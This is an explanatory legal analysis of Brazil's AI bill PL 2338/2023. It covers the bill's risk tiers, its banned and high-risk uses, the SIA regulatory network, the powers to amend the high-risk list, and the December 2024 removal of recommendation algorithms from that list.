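# Risk classification in Brazil's AI bill: the high-risk list, impact assessments and the SIA

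## The AI bill, its risk tiers and the regulators that form the SIA

PL 2338/2023 is a bill for a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has had it since March 2025. It would ban some uses of AI, allow others only if the people who make and use the systems take on extra duties, and apply a few general rules to the rest. A network of public bodies, the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), would apply the law. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate it.

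### From the jurists' draft to the Senate's vote

A committee of jurists appointed by the Senate wrote the first draft. It worked for a year under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor at the University of Brasília, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024). Zanatta and Rielli wrote for Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group that contributed to the draft and campaigned for the bill. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the jurists' work as a bill in May 2023. That August the Senate created a temporary committee, the CTIA, to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report, according to a June 2024 committee report by Senator Eduardo Gomes. Gomes was the CTIA's rapporteur, the legislator who drafts a committee's report and its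 revised text. Between June and December 2024 he put forward a series of substitute texts, each a full rewrite of the bill.

The CTIA approved the last of them on 5 December, and the full Senate adopted it five days later. The vote was symbolic: the chair declared the result without a roll call. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official file, lists four senators who recorded their dissent: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The news site Congresso em Foco left out Malta in its report that day. The senators made one wording change, in article 44, and rejected every floor amendment that its author had not withdrawn. Gomes's committee papers from that month therefore closely match the text the Chamber received.

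### Three tiers of risk

The bill classifies AI by how it is used, so the same technique, such as facial analysis, can fall into different tiers. If the police used it to identify people in a public square, remotely and in real time, the use would be classed as excessive risk, which the bill prohibits except in a few situations such as the search for a missing person. A company that used biometric software to read customers' emotions would be running a high-risk system, which the bill permits with extra duties. A phone that checks its owner's face before unlocking falls into neither tier, because the high-risk list excludes systems that only confirm a specific person's identity.

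A system's risk tier also determines the rights of the people it affects. Anyone who deals with an AI system, whatever its risk, would have a right to know that it is automated, to privacy, and to protection against unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system would also have a right to an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction, to contest it, and to have a human review it. However, trade secrets can limit the explanation, and the agent responsible may dispense with human oversight after showing that it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided that other effective measures replace it.

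Zanatta and Rielli, quoting an earlier study by their organisation, say the tiers are meant to "calibrate the weight of regulation" to the risk in a given context. Much of the private sector opposed this in 2021 and 2022 and wanted a law of principles with no tiers. Data Privacy Brasil answered in Senate hearings that such a law would be ineffective without specific rules for the most dangerous uses. The tiers survived, but Zanatta and Rielli say the version of 28 November 2024 shifted towards business interests by softening the duties attached to high risk.

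The bill sets separate duties for general-purpose and generative systems, because a model that can write, translate and program has no single use to classify. These duties are tied to "systemic risk", which the bill uses to mean potential harmful effects with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. *Complementação de Voto*, Gomes's report and substitute text of 3 December 2024, exempts from the law private non-commercial use by individuals, systems made and used solely for national defence, and services that only store or carry data for AI systems. Research and testing before a system reaches the market are also exempt, but tests in real conditions are not.

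### Developers, distributors and deployers

In the bill, an "AI agent" is a person or organisation, not software that acts on its own. There are three kinds. If a software company builds a program that ranks job applicants, a reseller offers it to employers, and a supermarket chain uses it to fill vacancies, each is a different kind of AI agent.

- The software company is the **developer**. It would hold that position even if it had commissioned the program from someone else, as long as it meant to market the program, or use it in a service of its own, under its own name or brand.
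- The reseller is the **distributor**, which makes a system available for others to use.
- The supermarket chain is the **deployer** ("aplicador" in Portuguese), which uses the system in its own name or for its own benefit. The definition also takes in configuring and maintaining the system, and supplying data for its operation.

Public bodies and individuals can hold any of these roles, with or without payment. A bank that built a credit model and used it on its own customers would fit the definitions of both developer and deployer.

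An agent's role can also change. Several senators proposed amendments under which an agent would take on a different role only after making a substantial or structural change to a system, not after merely changing its purpose. Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can by itself alter the level of risk. Because the bill classifies uses, an employer who began using a shift-scheduling program to choose whom to dismiss would make it high-risk without changing the code.

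### What each member of the SIA could do

Under the Senate text, the SIA consists of the ANPD, the sectoral authorities, a council for regulatory cooperation (CRIA) and a committee of experts (CECIA). Industry has no seats of its own. Senator Laércio Oliveira asked for three seats for employers' confederations, but Gomes refused, saying that the system exists to coordinate public bodies and does not represent sectors of society.

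The ANPD's main power would be to issue general rules on AI for the whole country. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion for Data Privacy Brasil, the law professor Palma (2025) interprets these rules as binding on the entire SIA. The ANPD would also set deadlines and procedures for the right to an explanation, taking into account the AI system's complexity and the size of the company behind it. It would have to cooperate formally with the sectoral authorities on guidelines for how people exercise their rights against each kind of agent.

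A sectoral authority is a federal body that already regulates a field, such as Anvisa for health products, the Central Bank for finance or Anatel for telecommunications. Each would write the specific rules for AI in its field, within the general rules set by the ANPD, and would keep its existing power to impose penalties. A firm selling software that reads medical scans would follow Anvisa's rules on diagnosis and the ANPD's deadline for giving a patient an explanation.

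CRIA and CECIA have supporting roles. CRIA is a forum where regulators work out a common position, and CECIA provides scientific and technical advice. Palma's account of who makes the rules focuses on the other two components, the ANPD and the sectoral authorities.

The bill's definition of the SIA rules out any hierarchical subordination among the regulators, yet the ANPD's general rules would bind them. If Anvisa believed that a supposedly general ANPD rule regulated the specifics of medical devices, neither body could order the other to give way. Palma calls coordination the most challenging part of the opinion, and finds that the bill sometimes blurs the division of powers by giving some to both the ANPD and the sectoral authorities, and by letting the ANPD regulate certain matters that would ordinarily fall to a sectoral authority. The opinion recommends a shared agenda of forthcoming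 rules, joint decisions, a procedure for settling conflicts, and changes to Brazil's 2019 law on regulatory agencies. The federal government has put its own rules for the SIA into a separate bill, PL 6237/2025.

### Activities with no regulator of their own

Article 47 would make the ANPD the AI regulator for economic activities that have no sectoral authority. The newspaper Brasil de Fato quotes the bill as granting "full" power to make rules, supervise and punish in such cases. The newspaper attributes this power to the SIA as a whole, but Gomes's report assigns it to the coordinating authority, which is the ANPD.

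Several senators tried to remove this residual role. Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus argued that the text granted the power twice, in articles 46 and 47, and concentrated too much authority in one body. Gomes replied that the provision filled a gap and created no overlap. He reworded article 47 to clarify that the coordinating authority would act only where no sectoral authority exists.

Palma's opinion gives the residual regulator a wider role, which includes watching over the soundness of the whole system and taking urgent measures when a use of AI threatens people's rights. That is hard to reconcile with Gomes's "only". The text's history better supports the narrow reading, because Gomes changed the wording to answer the charge of concentrated power. On that reading, the ANPD could act in a sectoral authority's field only through general rules, even if that authority did little about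 AI.

### Why the Senate gave up a single authority

Earlier versions of the bill had a central authority to enforce the law. Zanatta and Rielli say it was dropped in mid-2024, around the time of Gomes's June and July reports, and connect its removal with pressure from business. Companies in various industries favoured a system built on their existing regulators and wanted to avoid concentrating power in a new state agency. Zanatta and Rielli's organisation took part in the debate, but later events fit their account. Even after the central authority was dropped, senators attacked the ANPD's remaining power in the same terms.

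Palma also defends the network on its merits. AI is already used to monitor dams, analyse clinical tests and control motorway traffic, and Palma argues that no single "super agency" could have the technical knowledge or the budget to regulate all its uses well. Palma also argues that an agency with power over every industry would be an attractive target for capture, in which regulated companies come to steer their regulator. Technology moves quickly, and Palma expects sectoral authorities to notice changes sooner because they are closer to their markets. The argument about expertise is strong for medicine or banking, where a capable regulator exists. It is weaker for activities that nobody regulates closely today, for which even Palma relies on a central body, the ANPD. It is also less certain that the network would reduce capture, since a regulator that oversees a single industry can fall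 under that industry's influence too.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. In April, the Chamber's Speaker, Hugo Motta, decided to create a special committee for it, with 33 full members and one more seat that rotates among the smaller parties (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). Motta chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had steered Brazil's tax reform, as rapporteur, and Luísa Canziani became chair. The committee was due to start work on 20 May. A week later, its timetable scheduled public hearings between June and September 2025, starting with the definition of AI and the possible models of regulation (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). Ribeiro's report and the committee's vote were to follow. The committee was still gathering opinions that November, when it held a seminar in Fortaleza. Carneiro and Fernandes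 summarised the seminar for the committee's members in *Informação Técnica*.

On 9 June 2026 Motta postponed the floor vote. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the text was still being prepared and that progress depended on talks with the Senate first. Motta had a procedural reason to want those talks, because article 65 of the Constitution sends a bill amended by the second house back to the house where it began. The Senate would therefore have the last word on anything Ribeiro rewrote.

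By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October general election, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described its stage there and its rules on paying copyright holders. In early December the deputies passed a separate bill on technology companies and competition in digital markets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* (3 December 2026). News coverage up to then had not mentioned a Chamber report or vote on PL 2338/2023.

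## Who sets the prohibitions and who can change the high-risk list

Under the Senate text, only Congress could change the list of prohibited uses, but regulators could add to the high-risk list and decide what its entries cover. Article 13 lists the prohibitions and article 14 the high-risk uses. Articles 15 and 16 set out the SIA's powers over classification.

### The prohibited uses

Article 13 would forbid anyone to develop, implement or use AI systems:

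- meant to induce people to behave in ways that damage their own or others' health, safety or other fundamental rights;
- meant to exploit people's vulnerabilities, with the aim or effect of inducing such behaviour;
- meant to assess personality, characteristics or past behaviour to estimate the risk that someone will commit a crime or reoffend;
- meant to enable the production or spread of child sexual abuse material;
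- with which public authorities give people a universal score for their social behaviour or personality, and use it illegitimately or disproportionately to control access to goods, services and public policies;
- in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention;
- for remote biometric identification, in real time, in spaces open to the public, with four exceptions.

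The first four prohibitions depend on the system's purpose. For abuse material, this condition was added late. Gomes's report of 28 November 2024 described a ban on any system that made such material possible, whatever the agent's intention, but the text of 3 December put the ban under the words "with the purpose of". An image generator that some customers misuse would therefore probably not be banned, but its developer would still have to take measures against the misuse, as article 13 requires for every prohibited use. The weapons ban would mainly apply to the police and private parties, because the law exempts national defence.

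The exceptions for live biometric identification are:

- a criminal investigation or trial, if a judge has authorised the use in advance, there are reasonable signs that the person took part in the offence, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one;
- a search for victims of crime or missing people, or a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
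- a crime in progress that carries more than two years in prison, if the police tell a judge immediately;
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other restrictive orders from a court.

Any such use must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and the public official responsible must review the system's match. The exception for warrants is still wide, because a judge must sign the warrant but need not approve the use of cameras, and a camera can find a wanted person in a crowd only by scanning everyone in it. Senator Pacheco's original 2023 bill was stricter and would have required the police to have both a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation linked to an individual prosecution. Senator Mecias de Jesus wanted to delete the ban. Gomes refused because remote identification produces false matches and misses, particularly for already marginalised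 groups.

### Only Congress could add a ban

Article 15 empowers the SIA to identify new high-risk uses but does not mention excessive risk. Nothing in articles 13 to 16 allows a regulator to create or lift a prohibition, so either would take a new law. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights groups, interprets article 13 as allowing prohibitions to be added but not removed, though the article has no clause to that effect. It would also be strange for the bill to set criteria and a consultation for adding a high-risk use but neither for banning a use, which is more drastic.

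Article 18 of the 2023 bill made the competent authority responsible for updating the lists of both excessive-risk and high-risk systems. The authority had to apply the same criteria to both lists and consult the public and any regulator of the industry concerned. It could therefore have banned a use without a vote in Congress.

Regulators would still have considerable room to interpret the existing bans. Under article 12, the ANPD, working with the sectoral authorities, could reclassify a system after hearing the agent's defence. For example, if a betting company treated its recommendation software as ordinary marketing, but the ANPD found that it was built to identify compulsive gamblers and keep them playing, the ANPD could place it under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The ANPD would be applying a prohibition Congress had already made, and the company could challenge the decision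 in court.

Interpretation would matter most for crime prediction, because the prohibited and high-risk lists overlap. Article 13 prohibits systems that assess people's characteristics or past behaviour to estimate their risk of offending. Article 14 lists as high-risk, and so permits, systems with which administrative authorities predict offences by profiling individuals. The 2023 bill had classed both as high-risk, but the Senate moved only the first to the prohibitions. The European Union's AI Act avoids this overlap by banning such predictions only when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. The Brazilian text has no such criterion, so a regulator or a court would have to set one.

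The SIA could also ask Congress to act. Gomes added an article that requires the SIA to carry out periodic studies and give opinions on whether the law needs updating.

### The high-risk uses and their qualifiers

Article 14 names twelve uses, and several come with conditions that narrow them.

| Use | Conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|
| Safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity | Only with a relevant risk to people's physical safety and of unlawful or abusive interruption of essential services, and only if the system is decisive for the outcome or for access to the service |
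| Selecting students, assessing their progress or monitoring them | The system must be a "determining factor" in selection, or the assessment decisive for progress; monitoring purely for security is excluded |
| Recruiting, evaluating, promoting and dismissing workers | None |
| Deciding who receives essential public or private services, including welfare | The service must be essential |
| Ranking calls to essential public services, such as the fire brigade | None |
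| Helping judicial authorities to investigate facts and apply the law | Only with a risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law; administrative work is excluded |
| Autonomous vehicles in public spaces | Only with a relevant risk to people's physical safety |
| Assisting medical diagnosis and procedures | Only with a relevant risk to physical and mental integrity |
| Police searches of large data sets for behavioural patterns and profiles | None |
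| Administrative investigations that weigh evidence or predict offences by profiling | None |
| Biometric recognition of emotions | Systems that only confirm a specific person's identity are excluded |
| Deciding who may enter the country | None |

Under a further exclusion that applies to the whole list, a use is not high-risk if the AI is an intermediate technology that neither influences nor determines the result, or if it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts job applications to a standard format would probably be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants would not be, because the ranking influences the result even if a manager makes the final choice.

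Education has a higher threshold. Gomes narrowed that entry in November 2024 so that schools could use AI for support and administration. A program that suggests marks for teachers to accept or change might not be a "determining factor", even if teachers nearly always accepted its suggestions. But Gomes refused Mecias de Jesus's request to exempt court systems that work under human supervision, because people may trust an AI's output too much and fail to question it. Teachers could do the same, which weakens the distinction between supporting a decision and determining it.

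Credit scoring is missing from the list, although the 2023 bill named it. It could return through the entry on essential private services, if a regulator decided that credit is one.

### How the SIA could add a use

Article 15 assigns the power to change the high-risk list to the SIA as a whole. Article 16 divides the work and gives most of it to the sectoral authorities. Their position prevails on the technical and specific aspects of AI in the markets they regulate. They would draw up precise lists of what is and is not high-risk, and the rules on classifying new applications are addressed to them. The ANPD would issue general guidance on how AI affects fundamental rights and publish a consolidated list of the high-risk systems that the sectoral authorities define.

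If Anvisa declined to list a type of medical software, these articles would not let the ANPD list it instead. The ANPD could reclassify an individual product under article 12, but only in collaboration with the sectoral authorities. Where an economic activity has no sectoral authority, the ANPD's residual role under article 47 would presumably include classification. Neither arrangement fits the courts, whose use of AI is covered by article 14, because the bill defines sectoral authorities as bodies of the federal executive and judging cases is not an economic activity.

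To add a use, the regulator would have to consider how likely and how severe the harm to people would be. It would also have to base its decision on at least one of these criteria:

- unlawful or abusive legal effects, together with worse access to public or essential services;
- high potential for material or moral harm, or for unlawful discrimination;
- a significant effect on members of a vulnerable group;
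- how far the damage can be reversed;
- a record of significant harm;
- opacity that makes the system much harder to control or supervise;
- high potential for systemic harm, for example to cybersecurity;
- the extent and probability of the risks, taking into account safeguards and expected benefits;
- significant risks to physical, mental or social health;
- possible harm to the development or integrity of children and adolescents.

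Gomes's text of 3 December had an eleventh criterion, on the integrity of information, which senators removed as part of a deal, according to Brasil de Fato. The remaining criteria do not restrict a regulator much, because it needs only one of them and some are factors to weigh, with no threshold. "Degree of reversibility", for instance, sets no minimum for how irreversible the damage must be.

Before the authority regulates the high-risk list or classifies a new application, it must allow public participation and analyse the regulation's likely impact. It must also state the legal and administrative consequences of its decision, consider the practical difficulties that AI agents face, and provide a transition period. It may not impose abnormal or excessive burdens. Much of this wording comes from Brazil's general statute on interpreting and applying the law, which Congress amended in 2018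 to make officials weigh the consequences of their decisions.

In December 2024 Gomes added another clause, item (d) of article 16's fifth paragraph, and presented it as strengthening the regulators' duty to give reasons. The clause requires the consultation to give the affected industries a chance to be heard, but a regulator could do that and still explain its decision badly. The 2019 law on regulatory agencies would give companies some protection, because it already obliges bodies such as Anvisa and Anatel to state the factual and legal grounds for their decisions, but it does not cover the Central Bank.

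### Whether the SIA could remove a use

Article 15 provides for identifying new uses but not for deleting existing ones. Because article 14 would be part of a statute, a regulator could not repeal its entries, but it could narrow them considerably. Article 16 lets sectoral authorities list cases "not classified" as high-risk within the purposes that article 14 defines, and calls for continuous reclassification as technology and good practice develop. For example, Anvisa could not remove medical diagnosis from the list, but it could decide that software for measuring a tumour on a scan is not high-risk when a doctor checks each measurement. Developers and deployers could also petition a sectoral authority to find that their system is not high-risk.

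The bill does not limit how many such exceptions an authority may make. If the Central Bank exempted every kind of credit model banks use, the courts would probably have to decide whether it was still interpreting the law or rewriting it.

### The argument over an open list

Gomes defended an open, illustrative list. He thought a fixed list would make risk-based regulation static, because regulators could not respond to unforeseen uses. He also thought it would distort competition. If two companies sold equally dangerous products and only one of the products was on the list, the other company would avoid compliance costs, which he thought could harm Brazilian industry.

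The bill's history supports the first point. The jurists finished their draft in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, and senators later added separate duties for generative systems. The competition argument is less complete, because an open list helps only once a regulator has acted. Article 14 applies to "the following" purposes and article 15 sets a procedure for adding others, so a sufficiently dangerous use is not automatically high-risk, although the word "illustrative" could suggest that it is. The company with the unlisted product would keep its advantage until a regulator completed the article 15 procedure.

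Several senators wanted to give regulators less freedom. During the Senate debate, Brasil de Fato warned of a push to stop the SIA from designating any new high-risk systems. Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas proposed amendments to the classification rules. Gomes rejected most of them, but he accepted the senators' general concern and wrote that regulators' discretion in identifying new uses had to be reduced. The clause on hearing industry was his response to one of Mecias de Jesus's amendments. A company deciding whether to invest in a product has reason to want more than this clause, since a later classification could add an impact assessment and new rights for the people affected.

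Gomes also agreed to Lucas's request to remove the criterion on large-scale deployment. The 2023 bill had allowed the authority to consider whether a system was deployed on a large scale, judging by the number of people affected, the area covered, and how long and how often the system was used. Gomes reasoned that most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy regulatory burden. This confuses the amount of training data with the scale of deployment. A model trained on billions of documents may serve one small clinic, and a simple scoring formula may decide the benefits of millions of people. Senator Mara Gabrilli had suggested keeping the criterion but tying it to a risk of harm, which would have met the objection. Regulators could still consider the number of people affected under the criterion on the "extent" of risks.

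The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank whose members include large technology companies, has proposed treating high risk as a rebuttable presumption. A listed use would count as high-risk unless the company showed that its system was not, given its context and safeguards. This would spare harmless systems without shortening the list, but the company, which has the most to gain from a lower classification, would hold much of the evidence. The petition in article 16 is similar, except that the company has to apply to a regulator. The article does not specify whether the high-risk duties apply while the company waits for an answer.

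### How the European Commission can change its list

Gomes contrasted his flexible approach with a European one he called precautionary, and cited criticism of Europe's "static" regulation in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. He overstated the contrast, because article 7 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to add, modify and remove high-risk uses without a new law.

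The Commission has less freedom than the SIA to change its high-risk list. To add a use, the Commission must find that it belongs to one of the eight areas already listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education or employment, and that its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can veto the change. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that the removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Article 15 of the Brazilian bill does not limit the SIA to particular areas, set a comparable minimum level of risk or give Congress a special veto. Neither the SIA nor the Commission can add to the list of banned practices in its own system.

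### The government's bill on the SIA

PL 6237/2025, which the government sent to Congress in December 2025, addresses a constitutional weakness in the Senate's bill, PL 2338/2023. Article 61 of the Constitution reserves for the president the right to propose laws that create federal executive bodies, and the Supreme Court has applied the rule to laws that give such bodies new duties. A senator proposed PL 2338/2023, which would give the ANPD and other federal regulators many new duties. The president's signature would not cure the defect, because the Court can still strike down a law that the wrong person proposed. Without a separate bill from the president, the articles on the SIA would be open to challenge.

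The new bill would also place a council of ministers, the CBIA, in the SIA, along with the bodies that carry out national AI policy. According to the text reproduced by IAB (2026), the Brazilian lawyers' institute, the CBIA would set policies, guidelines and principles on AI to promote economic and technological development. The federal executive would decide which sectoral authorities belong to the SIA, as it would under the Senate's bill, according to a summary by the Câmara dos Deputados.

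The CBIA sets policy, but article 16 leaves the lists to the sectoral authorities and their publication to the ANPD. The council could still influence the lists, because regulators might hesitate to add a costly new classification if ministers had just issued guidelines that favoured rapid adoption. The power to choose the sectoral authorities has a more direct effect, since a regulator outside the SIA would have no list to write.

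The Chamber could still change any of this. Its rapporteur, Ribeiro, called for a "living law" on AI at a forum in Lisbon in June 2026, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase is consistent with a list that regulators can update, but it doesn't specify which regulators would do so. By 1 October the Chamber had 37 other proposals attached to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

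## How recommendation algorithms left the high-risk list

Until 3 December 2024 the high-risk list in article 14 had a thirteenth entry, for the algorithms that choose what people see online. Gomes deleted it that day. Two days later the CTIA approved a new article that would probably stop regulators from putting most such algorithms back on the list themselves.

### What the deleted item covered

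The item appears in Gomes's substitute text of 28 November. A system would have been high-risk if it met four conditions:

- an "internet application provider" used it, a term from Brazil's 2014 internet law for those who offer services through a connected device, from social networks to shops and news sites;
- it curated, spread, recommended or distributed content, on a large scale and with significant automation;
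- its objective was to maximise the time people spent on the service and their engagement with it;
- it could pose relevant risks to freedom of expression, access to information and other fundamental rights.

A large video app that orders its feed by how long each user is likely to watch would have met the first three conditions. A feed in date order would probably not have met the third. An online shop's suggestions are harder to classify, because they aim to sell products and a product listing may not be "content". The item did not mention moderation (removing or restricting posts), although a regulator might have treated some moderation as curation.

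How the rule applied would have depended largely on how regulators established a system's objective. A company could have described its aim as showing people relevant posts. To prove otherwise, a regulator would have needed internal evidence, such as the measure engineers had trained the system to increase. The text also did not specify how many users counted as "large scale".

### The duties it would have brought

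A platform that built its own recommendation system would have had the duties of both developer and deployer. It would have had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before release, test the system's safety and reliability, and document the tests and the degree of human oversight. It would also have had to check the results for unlawful discrimination, take measures against it, and provide enough information for others to interpret how the system worked. Sectoral authorities could have relaxed some of these duties.

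If recommendation algorithms had stayed on the high-risk list, users would have gained the rights that come with that classification. Someone whose feed kept filling with videos about extreme dieting could have asked for an explanation. A journalist whose posts had stopped reaching followers might have contested the ranking, because the bill also protects people whom a system affects indirectly. Human review of every complaint would have been expensive on a service that makes billions of recommendations a day, so platforms would probably have invoked the bill's exception for disproportionate effort. None of these duties would have required a platform to remove a post.

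### The deletion on 3 December

Before the vote, Brasil de Fato reported that Google, Meta and the industry confederation CNI were resisting the bill. In an opinion article published there, the researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins wrote that platforms and supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro had singled out the duties on content that social networks recommend. They also wrote that technology companies were presenting regulation as an obstacle to innovation. Both belong to Diracom, a communication-rights group, and wanted a stricter law. Neither article quotes the platforms' arguments against this item.

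Gomes had already tried to reassure critics in the text of 28 November. The bill uses the term "information integrity" for an environment that provides reliable, diverse and accurate information. Gomes rewrote the definition to state that its purpose was to promote freedom of expression, and he explained that nobody should use the concept for censorship.

Three senators still asked Gomes to remove internet applications from the high-risk list: Marcos Rogério, the leader of the opposition, in amendment 153, Mecias de Jesus in amendment 165 and Izalci Lucas in amendment 183. Gomes agreed in his report of 3 December. He called the item excessively generic and warned that its technical imprecision could harm important sectors, including some connected with the protection of fundamental rights, but did not name them. He added that the bill must never be used to impair freedom of expression. In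 his analysis he accepted amendments 165 and 183, but the formal vote at the end of the report lists 165 as partly accepted and 183 as both accepted and partly accepted. The item was removed from the text despite this discrepancy.

Gomes also rejected amendment 189, by Senator Rogério Carvalho of the governing Workers' Party. The amendment would have made it high-risk to distribute, prioritise, amplify or alter content on a large scale on services that children use, probably use or find notably attractive, or that affect their fundamental rights. Unlike the deleted item, it applied even if the aim was not to maximise engagement. Gomes replied that article 13 already protected minors through its ban on systems meant to enable child sexual abuse material. That ban would not cover a feed that shows a 13-year-old a stream of lawful videos about self-harm. A stronger objection would have been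 that the amendment was too broad, since almost any large website could affect children's rights in some way.

Gomes rejected the second part of Amendment 153, which would have deleted risk to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism as a criterion for adding high-risk uses. He replied that the United Nations, Unesco and the G20 had all discussed information integrity at length, and that algorithms which mediate public debate should not improperly filter information. His argument resembles the case for keeping the item he had just deleted, because recommendation systems are the main algorithms that do such filtering.

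He also refused Marcos Rogério's amendment 157, which would have reserved the regulation of content moderation and recommendation for a separate law.

### The reversal on 5 December

Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the transcript of the committee's meeting, shows Gomes reading out a revised report that reversed both refusals. He removed the information-integrity criterion and accepted amendment 157, which became article 77. He also removed article 31, which would have required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and information integrity before selling a system.

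| Provision | 28 November | 3 December | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems on the high-risk list | In the text | Out | Out |
| Information integrity as a criterion for new high-risk uses | In the text | In the text | Out |
| Risk duties for generative AI developers (article 31) | In the text | In the text | Out |
| Separate law required for content moderation and recommendation (article 77) | Absent | Absent | In the text |

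Gomes gave freedom of expression as the reason for these changes. His argument was not new that week, so politics better explains the timing. An Agência Brasil report republished by Brasil de Fato describes a deal between the government and the opposition that let the committee approve the bill without a recorded vote. The opposition did not get everything it wanted. By rejecting Marcos Rogério's amendment 154, Gomes kept serious violations of information integrity and the democratic process among the incidents that article 42 would require agents to report. He also kept information integrity among the bill's founding principles.

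Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, told the committee that he wanted to debate amendments 153 and 157 again on the Senate floor. He played down the loss to Agência Brasil, saying that Gomes had removed a rather confusing provision and that the principle of information integrity was unharmed. The full Senate left the deal intact when it passed the bill on 10 December.

### The argument over free expression

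In *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* (2024), Rogério relied on article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Brazil has incorporated into its law, to justify amendment 157. He took from it a test that any restriction on expression must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. He concluded that only a specific statute, not a regulator's rules, should restrict expression online, including through rules on AI.

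The argument is strongest against the information-integrity criterion. A regulator that could classify a system by its risk to "political pluralism" would have to judge political debate, and a platform might suppress lawful posts to avoid trouble with the regulator. The argument is weaker against the deleted item, which Congress itself would have enacted. That item required platforms to test and explain their systems without telling them what to remove, though it left regulators the important decision of which risks were "relevant".

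Gomes's complaint that the item was too generic also has some merit, since "large scale" and "other fundamental rights" could cover a lot. But the high-risk list still contains open terms such as "essential" services, which the bill leaves regulators to define more precisely. Gomes could have narrowed the item with a minimum number of users, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for its strictest duties. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their recommendation systems and offer users a version that does not rely on profiling.

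The European example also supports Marcos Rogério's position, because the EU put these duties in a law on platforms and left recommendation systems off the AI Act's high-risk list. Brazil has no general law of that kind, and its best-known attempt, PL 2630/2020, stalled in the Chamber in 2023. Waiting for a specific law would leave recommendations to adults without comparable duties until Congress passed one.

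Senator Humberto Costa, of the Workers' Party, defended information integrity on different grounds. He told the committee that the dispute was artificial because the bill dealt with those who produce AI, not those who spread false information. He argued that if someone pays an AI service to write an article, the information in it should be reliable. This is a good argument for keeping article 31, which applied to generative systems, but it gives little support to the item on recommendation algorithms, since they mostly spread what other people have made.

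The groups that had campaigned for the bill accepted the deal but disliked parts of it. Zanatta and Rielli, writing for Data Privacy Brasil, viewed the committee's consensus "very positively" and urged both houses to pass the bill, but discussed the 5 December changes as possible setbacks. Gomes thanked Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the digital-rights coalition, for supporting his text. André Fernandes, a member of the coalition, told Agência Brasil that the changes diluted the bill again and were made under pressure from the rapporteur's pro-Bolsonaro base. He thought they might have little effect because information integrity remained a founding principle.

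### Whether the SIA could put them back

Without article 77, the SIA could probably have used its general power to add recommendation systems to the list. The criteria on mental health and children's development would both have applied. Social networks have no obvious sectoral authority, so the task would probably have fallen to the ANPD under its residual role.

Article 77 is a serious obstacle to the ANPD classifying social-media feeds as high-risk. In Zanatta and Rielli's translation, regulation of the circulation of online content that may affect freedom of expression "may only be done through specific legislation", and the article expressly includes the use of AI for moderation and recommendation. By classifying feeds as high-risk, the ANPD would be regulating recommendation through an administrative rule instead.

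Neither of the ANPD's possible replies is convincing. It could argue that "legislação", the Portuguese word in article 77, sometimes includes decrees and regulations. But Rogério wrote that the purpose was to prevent rules below the level of statute, and Gomes accepted the amendment to avoid restrictive interpretations of free expression. The ANPD could also argue that the AI law would itself be a statute that authorised the classification. If that law's general power were enough, article 77 would have almost no effect, since the SIA would always be acting under it.

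A narrower classification might survive a court challenge. The article concerns regulation that may affect freedom of expression, so a court could allow the SIA to list systems that recommend loans or medicines, for example, if it saw them as commercial tools rather than channels for speech. Music and video services would be harder cases because artistic work is also expression.

Removing the information-integrity criterion matters more for systems outside article 77, such as a chatbot that gives voters false information about candidates. Fernandes may be partly right that the change will have little effect on these systems. Another criterion, on the extent and probability of risks, refers to the bill's founding principles, which still include information integrity and the democratic process. A regulator could use it to address some of the same risks, although companies would point out that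 the Senate deliberately removed the criterion that covered them directly.

### What would still apply to recommendation systems

The bill would still regulate recommendation systems outside the high-risk list. People would have the rights that it attaches to every AI system, including the right to know that a system is automated. Article 17 would require every agent to keep its systems safe and respect the rights of those affected. A platform would therefore have to disclose that software orders its feed, but would not have to explain why it showed someone a particular video.

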